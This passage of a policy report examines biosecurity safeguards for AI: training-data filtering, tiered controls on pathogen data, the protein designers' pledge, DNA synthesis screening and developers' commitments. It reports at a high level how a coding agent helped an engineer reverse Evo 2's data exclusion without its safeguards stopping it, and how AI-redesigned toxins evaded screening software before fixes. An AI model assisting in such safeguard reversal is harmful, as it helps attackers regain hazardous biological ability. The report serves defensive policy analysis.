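Filtering did not significantly lower the model's scores on prose, code or general knowledge. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons that the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect models with much more. Chen and colleagues also did not determine how much of the lost ability further training would restore.

Their attempts to improve the filter show how hard it is to define hazardous text. A large language model was the best of six methods at recognising harmful documents in a set of artificial examples. But the filter no longer reduced hazardous knowledge when the team added the model as a second check on real documents. When they set the cut-off to remove more text, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most.

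### Finer filters in 2026

The main advance since then is a method that removes less text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens from training and kept the rest of each document. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology.

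On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable drop in biology performance. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If the trend continues, filtering should work well for leading models, but these are far larger than any tested.

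Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. This weakens a common objection to exclusion, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes an alternative for text that is hard to classify. The developer trains the model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of its parameters, and then erases that part. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. In principle, a developer could keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the one without that part.

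However, the knowledge that developers most want to remove is narrower than whole fields such as medicine and biology, and closer to useful science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrower behaviours. A developer may therefore have to choose between a broad exclusion that works better and a narrow one that leaves in more material useful for research.

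Outsiders know little about the choices companies have made. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the organisation supplied lists of dangerous topics and datasets for filtering the training data of several frontier models, so some companies have at least had expert help. Keeping such lists private is sensible, because they would show an attacker what to look for. There seems to be less reason for a company to withhold how much filtering reduced its model's hazardous and harmless abilities.

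### When expertise becomes cheap

Later training can restore part of what a developer left out, as Brixi and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both acknowledge. The protection that exclusion provides therefore depends on how much skill, computing power and data an attacker would need to reverse it.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. Someone who can run 100 steps of further training can usually run thousands more, so even 10,000 steps is a modest barrier in absolute terms. Good data is harder to get. The fairly harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous collection would probably require rarer expertise. This argument is weaker for tools like Evo 2, because scientists have already published many of the viral genomes Evo 2's makers excluded.

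The need for skill used to be a further obstacle, but the GovAI paper suggests that coding agents are removing it. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no previous experience in biology, used an agent to reverse part of Evo 2's data exclusion in a weekend. Black, an expert, had earlier spent several weeks on similar work. The agent did most of the technical work, and its safeguards never stopped it.

The comparison exaggerates the agent's contribution, since Lukosiute could build on published work that had not been available to Black. There was also no control group, and an AI engineer already has experience training models. The recovered ability was limited, as the altered model improved on the viruses used to train it, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the immediate danger low because other public models already do better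 at such tasks. Even so, the result undermines any safeguard that depends on retraining being difficult, and future agents will probably need less help.

The paper concludes that leaving hazardous data out of training slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It advises makers of powerful biological AI tools to also limit access to vetted users. It advises makers of language models to test whether their agents can help someone alter a biological tool or build a new one. Most companies already test how well agents use existing tools, but apparently none systematically studies whether agents can help alter or build them.

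If agents make programming easy, data becomes the scarcer input. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, an earlier model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion, or 240,000 times the lower figure. This gap suggests that controlling new data could be far more effective than controlling who trains models, but it offers no protection once data is public, because attackers can then use it for free. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but are uncertain, since some narrow dangerous tasks may need little of it.

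### Grading pathogen data by risk

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments and funders restrict a narrow set of new pathogen data and leave the rest open. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

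| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Registered users, with records of access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection | People with a confirmed identity |
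| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | People who pass screening in advance |

Scientists would use data from the top two levels inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way in England, but no one has yet used such a system to train a large AI model. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid anyone to take the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data out of the environment. A university group could study such a model but not publish it for download.

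In the American version, Congress would pay public or private bodies to build the secure platform, and user fees would help cover its running costs. An independent Pathogen Data Board, including experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules.

This arrangement would move the main decision away from AI developers. With data exclusion, each developer decides what its own model should not learn, and a less careful developer can still train on the material others leave out. Controls on the data would apply to all of them. They would also apply earlier, when a funder decides to pay for an experiment and the state's rules determine who may see the results. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote both papers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data are risky, so some developers make their "best guess". She also co-authored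 Evo 2, so she has seen such a decision from the developer's side. The case against letting scientists or companies regulate themselves from start to finish also supports moving the decision away from developers.

Careful developers might welcome a change that kept attackers from obtaining the data needed to restore a model's missing ability. Publishing the model's weights would then be less dangerous, and small groups could rely less on complicated safeguards of their own.

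The proposal covers only data that nobody has yet released, so it cannot fix the weakness in Evo 2. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, argues that removing public data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. Scientists have yet to produce most of the very large datasets that will be used to train the next generation of models, and Yassif sees more promise in controlling those.

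### Weaker models and disputed boundaries

Doctors often most need good models of the same viruses that worry biosecurity experts. Chan and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Evo 2's developers excluded a broad range of viruses from its training data, including those that infect humans, crops and livestock, so the model cannot reliably help a laboratory monitor human viruses for dangerous mutations. A vaccine team could retrain the model on the missing viruses, but the safeguard is fragile because such retraining is possible.

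According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), developers who want to keep a hazardous ability out of a biological model generally have to exclude large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI systems draw on all the data available. Controlled access is less restrictive because vetted scientists can still train on the material, though they would face delays, fees and a requirement to work inside another organization's computer system.

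Delay would do the most harm during an epidemic, when laboratories around the world need to compare results within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The exemption is hard to avoid, but it would release data on a virus that had just proved able to spread, and nobody could recall the data once the outbreak ended.

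Scientists also disagree about which data are hazardous. The five levels are based on the assumption that a model learns dangerous abilities mainly from experiments showing what a virus's genes do, and much less from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If larger models can predict the properties at levels 3 and 4 in the same way, the scheme would protect the wrong data, and a regulator would have to restrict ordinary sequences that thousands of laboratories share every day.

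The levels mention only viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins would remain at level 0, even though two of the five cases that Anthropic disclosed involved toxins. Yassif considers it an open question whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a much wider range of biology. Adding categories would close gaps but burden more researchers, including many whose work could not start a pandemic.

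Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to replace their provisional categories with precise rules that name the virus families, kinds of experiment and quantities of data covered. To write such rules, scientists would need to train matched models with and without each type of data, a comparison that is missing for Evo 2. The rules would also have to extend beyond the United States, because if one country restricts a dataset, a laboratory in another could still produce similar data and post it online.

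## Protein designers' pledges and the screening of synthetic DNA

Developers can withhold data from their own models and restrict access to them, but they can also support safeguards that other people run. Protein designers promised to do so in March 2024 in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (Carter, Curtis and colleagues, 2024). Two of its ten voluntary commitments concern synthetic DNA, which most protein designers buy from specialist companies.

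### Who wrote the pledge and who signed it

The pledge grew out of a summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design in Seattle on 25 October 2023. According to UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit*, leading academics met representatives of industry, philanthropy and government, including the White House science office. Ten people then prepared the text, including the protein designer Jeffrey Gray, the institute's executive director Lynda Stuart, and Sarah Carter, who later co-wrote NTI's framework for managed access.

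UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed the pledge when the university announced it. The pledge had 154 signatures a week after its launch, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), and it had 186 by 24 April 2025. So only 32 people joined in the thirteen months after the first week, although the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* invites every senior researcher in the field to sign.

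The signatories include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu from the team behind Evo 2, and scientists at several Chinese universities. GeekWire noted that nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signers, and a company spokesperson pointed to Google's own AI principles. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025. But people sign as individuals, so their signatures do not bind their employers, and a scientist at a large company may have little say over whether it publishes a model's weights.

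### Ten commitments and what an outsider could check

The right-hand column of the table is a judgement about each commitment, because the pledge has no procedure for checking any of them.

| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm | No, because it depends on a judgement about likely effects |
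| 2. Support the response to outbreaks and other emergencies | Partly. Joint projects are visible, but there is no minimum |
| 3. Buy synthetic DNA only from makers that screen to industry standards | Yes, given purchase records or papers that name the supplier |
| 4. Support better DNA screening | Partly. Some of this work is public and some confidential |
| 5. Keep evaluating one's own design software, and reduce any meaningful risks | Only if the developer publishes the evaluation |
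| 6. Support better methods of evaluation | Partly, from published research |
| 7. Review the field's abilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Outsiders can confirm that a meeting took place, but not what people said there |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | No. Reports may be confidential, and silence may mean that there was nothing to report |
| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of one's research | Yes, by reading what accompanies a paper or a new tool |
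| 10. Revise the pledge when needed, and share it with newcomers | Revisions are visible, but conversations with newcomers are not |

The third commitment is the most precise. Carter, Curtis and colleagues suggest supporting it by keeping a shared list of suitable DNA makers or by making screening a condition of publication. The commitment also gives the signatories some power as customers, since a DNA maker that screened badly would lose their orders.

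The fifth commitment matters more for AI and is much harder to check. If a laboratory releases a tool without publishing an evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether it looked for risks and found none or never looked. Signatories start from a presumption of openness and promise to limit access to a system only if it has "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", so a group that never looks for risks never has to restrict anything. Each signatory may also carry out the commitments in whatever way is "appropriate for them", and the text names nobody to monitor compliance or expel a member.

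### What signatories have done since

Signatories have kept their promise to meet. Rosetta Commons (2025) lists a roundtable on biosecurity in August 2024 and a workshop in Copenhagen that November. These meetings and the survey that found wide disagreement about restricting tools led to the comments that Curtis and colleagues sent to NIST.

A larger workshop followed in January 2025, the day after a public event described in Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) sets out the workshop's recommendations to scientists, policymakers and funders: DNA screening that copes better with AI designs, a fuller assessment of the risks and benefits of particular design abilities, and lasting forums where scientists and policy specialists can meet. The DNA screening is a safeguard that other companies run. The call for a fuller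 assessment shows that protein designers were still working out which abilities to worry about ten months after promising to evaluate their tools.

CEPI, the vaccine funder, says it bases the biosecurity practices for its planned platform of data and AI tools on the 2024 pledge. Some signatories went further in their own work. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left viruses out of its training data, though it is not known whether they would have done so without the pledge.

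The pledge does not require signatories to report what they have done, so the evidence comes mostly from those who chose to publish something. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public list of tool developers' announcements, allows some checking. Its entry for AlphaFold 3 records that the developers acknowledged dual-use risk, consulted experts and the scientific community, and ran evaluations, but this kind of entry cannot show how good the evaluations were.

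### Why the pledge turns on DNA synthesis

Carter, Curtis and colleagues focus on DNA because a protein design is harmless until someone makes the protein. To make one, a laboratory normally starts with DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories order that DNA from a company. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that these orders are the most promising place to intervene because they show what someone wants to make and who wants it. The developer of a protein design tool can see neither when the tool runs on a private computer.

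On the day the pledge appeared, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Meta, called for controls on synthesis machines and their firmware, "not the AI research itself", in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He said he had signed the pledge, although its website lists him as a supporter and not a signatory. His position went further than the pledge, which also commits developers to evaluate their software and to limit the release of tools with risks they cannot resolve.

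There are good reasons for LeCun's view. Hundreds of groups build biological AI tools, and many give them away, whereas far fewer companies make DNA. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which began with five firms, now has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries, its chair James Diggans told Microsoft Research in a podcast. Screening DNA orders applies to designs from every tool, including those whose developers can no longer control them, and does not require anyone to predict what a new model might enable. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who signed the pledge, partly agrees with LeCun. He argued in the same podcast that safeguards should apply more to the whole system and less to individual models, because a tool that is good at designing useful proteins will also be good at designing harmful ones.

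The first difficulty is coverage. Screening is largely voluntary, and AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that companies already sell benchtop machines that let a laboratory work from a design without going through a gatekeeper. LeCun's proposal would cover these machines if regulators could secure the firmware, but it would still miss harm that needs no custom DNA. For example, a language model might help someone work with an organism taken from nature, or troubleshoot an experiment already under way, without any DNA maker seeing an order.

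*Beyond sequence similarity* explains that screening software usually compares an order with known sequences of concern, so it may clear a hazard that does not closely resemble any of them. The companies' checks on customers still apply, though they have the same weakness against insiders as any other vetting. AI design tools make unfamiliar sequences much easier to produce. If screening often misses such sequences, LeCun's division of labour fails for the designs that AI research has made possible.

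### The Microsoft study

The best evidence on this comes from a project led by Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and published in *Science* in October 2025. The project began when Horvitz was preparing for a workshop he was organising with Arnold, Baker and Stuart (evidently the Seattle summit). He asked Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a well-known toxin so that screening software would miss it. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of the designs through their screening systems, which failed to catch them.

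The main study was much broader. It started with 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins under export controls or of similar concern and 10 came from viruses. The researchers used three open-source models to produce 76,080 redesigned versions, and four developers of screening software tested whether their products flagged them. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, but used computer predictions to estimate which versions were more likely to work like the originals.

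Before any updates, two of the four screening products did fairly well, one gave mixed results and one let most of the designs through, according to a news account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. *Science*'s news story, *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, reported that the worst product missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. Three of the four developers then updated their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the preprint of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the updates.

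The 97% applies only to the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to work, not to all 76,080. The remaining 3% does not measure the chance that an attack would succeed, because nobody knows how many of the missed designs would do anything harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that laboratory work would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

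It is also hard to say how often anyone tries to order something dangerous. Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He finds this reassuring, and the number of would-be attackers may well be close to zero. But a company can refer only the orders it detects, and the study had shown that some screening products detected far less than their users believed.

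### Fixing the flaw before publishing it

The way Microsoft handled the discovery is at least as useful a precedent as the detection rates. Horvitz and Wittmann followed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw normally tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. They shared the first results with a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office. They then assembled a team that included DNA makers, software developers and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

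Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on tests and fixes. Around July 2024, the team told members of the gene synthesis consortium about the flaw and directed them to the updated software. The preprint appeared that December. Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms fixed the original problem within a week or two, and that the team spent most of the next two years deciding how much to publish.

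Some experts wanted the team to publish everything so that others could build better defences, and some wanted it to share as little as possible. The journal's reviewers then asked for sensitive details that the team had left out of the paper. As a compromise, the team published the general findings and sorted the riskier data and software into tiers, and IBBIS controls access to them. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply to them, whereas most refused users of AI models cannot expect as much.

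Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and material can be released once it is no longer dangerous. According to Horvitz, no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before. The arrangement allowed the final paper to include much that the preprint had left out. Protein designers who had signed the pledge told Alexanian in January 2025 that this paper was much more convincing than several others they had read, which warned about AI and biosecurity but contained little data.

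The study has weaknesses as a model of oversight. The software's developers helped test it and co-wrote the results. A follow-up paper identifies the products only by number, so a DNA maker choosing between them cannot tell which did worst. Microsoft also did not have to restrict anything it sells, so this responsibility was easier to take on than running a costly filter. Still, Microsoft did not simply publish a striking result in 2023 and leave the DNA makers to deal with it.

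### How long the repaired software will work

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in July 2026, tested the updated products under harder conditions. Two of the four performed well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved on their earlier results. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the updated software.

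For now, the evidence supports LeCun better than the first results did, but only because today's design tools are limited. Wittmann and colleagues warn that existing screening software would become ineffective if AI could reliably design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screeners would then need software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does. Researchers have begun to build such systems, but none was ready for use when the paper appeared.

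This undermines the idea that society can control synthesis and leave AI research alone. How well screening works depends on what design tools can do, and their developers are usually the first to know. Schneier, a computer security specialist, expects AI's ability to create something deadly to improve faster than its ability to detect the components. That is a guess, and better models of protein function should help with both. But a screening company that learns about a new design method only when it is published will be behind for at least as long as it takes to write a fix. Alexanian wants a regular channel through which AI developers can warn screeners before they publish, and Diggans would like someone to repeat the Microsoft study every six months.

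### Watermarks and DeepMind's bioresilience programme

Google DeepMind is working on a more direct link between design tools and DNA makers. Its SynthID technology puts a hidden signal into AI-generated images and text that software can later detect. In July 2026, *Our approach to bioresilience* announced that the company was adapting SynthID to biology so that DNA makers could recognise AI-generated sequences that might be risky. The work was still in development, and the company gave no figures for how reliably the mark could be detected.

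A watermark would show where a sequence came from but not whether it was dangerous, and most AI-designed proteins are meant for medicine or basic research. A missing watermark would prove very little, because the designer might have used a tool that does not add one. Watermarks would probably be most useful for hosted tools, whose developers could help trace a worrying order to an account. A user of an open tool could remove the code that adds the mark.

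NTI had suggested a related idea in 2024. A design tool would record how someone produced a design and sign the record cryptographically, so that a DNA maker could use it to judge the customer's intentions. If a watermark leads to extra checks and delays, honest scientists have a reason to choose tools without one. A signed record could instead give them a reason to choose tools that provide it, if it sped up legitimate orders, although DNA makers would still have to examine orders without one.

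Watermarking is a small part of a programme that Google DeepMind runs with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. They report more than 15 partnerships over twelve months with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. Some of the work aims to detect outbreaks sooner. For example, the AI agent AlphaEvolve can improve the algorithms that analyse all the genetic material in a sample, which makes it cheaper to look for new pathogens. Isomorphic Labs has also set up a unit to design treatments during an outbreak, and Google DeepMind gives trusted researchers early access to its latest systems for work on vaccines.

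These defences would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks, which is a strong reason to build them even if misuse never happens. Their wider use also makes them hard to count as safeguards on a model. A faster vaccine limits the damage after an attack has begun, and the announcement contains no estimate of how much time the programme would save. The companies present the programme alongside their testing and monitoring of Gemini and do not suggest that it could replace them.

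### The open letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked Congress in an open letter to make DNA screening compulsory. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter, which had 69 signatories according to the American commission on biotechnology and national security (NSCEB, 2026).

Quartz (2026) names five leaders of AI developers among them:

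- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind
- Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI
- Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that the chief executives had set aside fierce competition to sign. Meta's inclusion is notable because the company has published the weights of many of its language models, and DNA screening is one of the few safeguards that still work after weights are released.

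The signatories want DNA and RNA makers to screen every order and keep records. Record-keeping gets less attention than screening, but the Microsoft study suggests it matters because screening software can have gaps. After an update closes a gap, a company needs good records to check whether anyone used it in an earlier order.

A law like this would cost AI companies very little, since the DNA makers would do the work. But leaders of American DNA companies signed too, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) emphasises, so the request to Congress came partly from the industry the law would regulate. DNA companies have a commercial reason to support such a law, because a company that screens carefully is at a disadvantage against one that does not.

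Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026), published the same day, supports the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that would add enforcement and a form of inspection to the duty to screen. The company calls screening essential but "not a comprehensive solution". It also wants policy to cover specialised design tools, automated laboratories and the agents that connect them, as well as the most advanced general-purpose models.

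### An addition to a developer's own limits, or a replacement?

Supporting DNA screening would be a poor substitute for an AI company's safeguards on the models it hosts. The company's filters or investigators may detect a dangerous project months before anyone orders DNA, or detect one that never requires an order. But DNA makers may catch someone who used an open model that no AI company was monitoring. Diggans, whose industry would carry the burden if AI developers did less, was relieved to hear Wittmann agree that DNA makers should not be the "sole bulwark against misuse".

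There is no sign that the companies whose leaders signed the letter have relaxed their filters because of it. The danger is more likely to arise in decisions about releasing model weights. A developer could reasonably argue that a model adds less risk if DNA makers screen well. The developer should then have to show how well they screen designs from that model, and who would notice if screening later got worse. A general reference to "downstream safeguards" would let a developer take credit for screening that is still mostly voluntary.

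The university group differs in that helping DNA makers may be the most useful thing it can do once its tool is public. It should still decide carefully what to train on and what to publish. It could, for example, give screening companies a new design tool some weeks before everyone else and wait for them to test their software against it. This would cost far less than hosting the tool for years and fit the pledge's fourth commitment.

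The screeners would need enough staff to run the tests. The Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. AI companies could pay for more such staff without waiting for Congress, much as Microsoft paid IBBIS to look after its data.

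## How far voluntary practice is followed, and what law adds

A developer can promise a safeguard, use it, let outsiders check it, or be legally required to have it, and any of these can happen without the others. The makers of Evo 2 left viruses out of its training data although no law required it. The signatories of the protein designers' pledge promised to evaluate their tools, but nobody checks whether they do. Writers often quote a figure about one of these four things as if it described another, so it matters what each study measured.

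### Safeguards on biological AI tools

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. It also states that 23% of the top tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These two often-cited findings come from separate studies with very different samples.

The 3% figure appears to come from a database built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov describe more than 360 models and report that fewer than 3% had any safeguards, such as data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals or access controls. They prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, so a sample full of obscure tools can't explain the low figure.

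Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a larger update from April 2026, reached almost the same figure with a different method. The team searched academic databases for papers on biological models released since September 2024 and got roughly 34,000 results. Language models screened the abstracts, then the full papers, and extracted details such as training data and safeguards. That left 1,196 biological models, and researchers reviewed the 72 most notable by hand. Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented pre-release risk assessment.

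The overall figure of 3.2% with safeguards combines two very different groups, leading language models and biological tools. The published percentages imply that about 21 of 22 language models (95%) had safeguards, compared with about 17 of some 1,170 biological tools (1.4%). Roughly six of those 17 tools had filtered training data.

The true figure may be somewhat higher. Researchers checked every entry that listed a safeguard, but most entries that listed none had no human review, so mistakes would mostly make the figure too low. A developer may also restrict a tool without saying so in the paper. However, Epoch AI recorded only whether a safeguard existed, and some of those it counted would do little to stop a determined user.

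A low figure alone is not evidence of negligence. Tools for protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half the database, and many of them carry so little risk that NTI's framework would let anyone download them. To show that developers neglect safeguards, a study would have to count how many of the tools that need safeguards have them.

The 23% figure comes from the Global Risk Index, which comes closer to identifying those tools. The index is a joint project of RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes its method. The team collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, with 890 from a literature search, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. It judged that 367 of them might have frontier capabilities and selected 57 of those to cover a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant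 abilities. It then rated each of the 57 on what it could contribute to misuse and on its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools (23%) "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they deserve a closer look case by case. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are open source. With so few tools, changing the open-source status of just one would move that share by almost eight percentage points.

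The 23% also can't be applied to all 1,131 tools to estimate that about 260 are of high concern. The team picked the 57 for their advanced abilities, so the other 1,074 are probably less dangerous on average. The open-source share needs care because availability was one component of the score, so a tool may have landed in the Red group partly because anyone could download it.

The public can't work out how many of the 13 Red tools had safeguards, though this would be the most useful figure to have. Epoch AI redacts its safeguard data and shares it only with people who have a legitimate interest. The index does not name its 57 tools, which Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret as a deliberate precaution. Both choices are sensible, since a list of dangerous and unprotected tools would help an attacker. But a trusted group with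 access to both lists could publish the number without naming any tools. The eight fully open tools could have only safeguards that still work after download, such as data exclusion.

The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* names the tools it covers. In 2025 its two compilers collected between 10 and 20 examples of what developers had said or done about misuse, and sorted them by action, such as consulting experts, curating training data, testing for dual-use risk or publishing the results. Because they looked for statements, the collection can't show what share of developers say nothing. It is more useful to a small group writing its first statement, since it reproduces the exact wording others have used.

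### Language-model companies against their own promises

Nearly all the leading language models have some safeguards, so the better question is whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

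The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the first six places. Membership may encourage good practice, or large developers with safety teams may simply be more likely both to join forums and to publish more.

Two of the commitments bear directly on biological misuse. One is to have people try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model, including help with biological weapons. The other is to protect unreleased weights, because anyone who steals them can do whatever a user of an open model can do. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

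A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so it does not show that a company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defences, and for most of the commitments they never promised to publish anything. Some of the 11 also do little model training of their own. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should specify what evidence would show they had been met, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done.

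A company that promised little can keep all its promises and still do too little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore grades what companies do against what a panel of experts thinks they should do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June.

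| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades cover every kind of serious risk, so they are only a rough guide to how developers handle biological risk. Each reviewer also chose how to weight the indicators, so a one-step difference between developers ranked next to each other means little. The gap between the top three and the bottom five is too wide to be explained by differences in weighting.

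The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level. But a company can weaken its promises while strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic's biological filters were much broader in 2026 than in 2023, when its promise to pause was at its firmest, even though it had since given itself more room to release a model its rivals might match. Judging whether a company has become more or less careful therefore requires tracking both its promises and its safeguards.

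### Developers that publish their weights

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, three Chinese companies that have released the weights of capable language models, had no published safety framework when the institute collected its evidence. The reviewers thought the companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiatives. They did find some safety work. Z.ai had part of an incident response system, and Alibaba Cloud divided the work between its model team and its security team. But without a framework, outsiders can't tell what level of biological ability would lead any of the three to keep a model's weights private.

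Nationality doesn't explain the gap well. Mistral, a French company that also publishes weights, came last of the nine even though Europe has the most developed AI law. In the United States, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, and OpenAI deliberately trained a dangerous version of its open-weight models before releasing them in 2025. American companies that publish weights have at least written down a rule that others can hold them to, which matters because they can't apply it after release.

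### From self-assessment to outside checks

Most of the evidence above comes from what companies chose to publish. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI and rates leading developers' voluntary commitments among the worst, "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. Its main criticism is that the same company defines safety, judges whether it has met the definition and interprets the result. But it acknowledges that several companies have delayed or restricted models because of their own tests, so self-assessment has had some effect.

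External tests depend less on the company's own judgement. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because the company works with a range of external testers. Manlangit and colleagues regard the British institute as the most promising of the government institutes that test models, but they leave open whether its evaluations will ever lead to binding recommendations.

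Private organisations also test models, but their tests can be narrower than a reader would assume. SecureBio evaluated OpenAI models that followed GPT-5.4, using questions that ranged from general biology to practical troubleshooting. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. It also said that it had not systematically tested how well the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated user. When a company announces that outsiders have tested a model, the tests may have covered the model's abilities, its safeguards or both.

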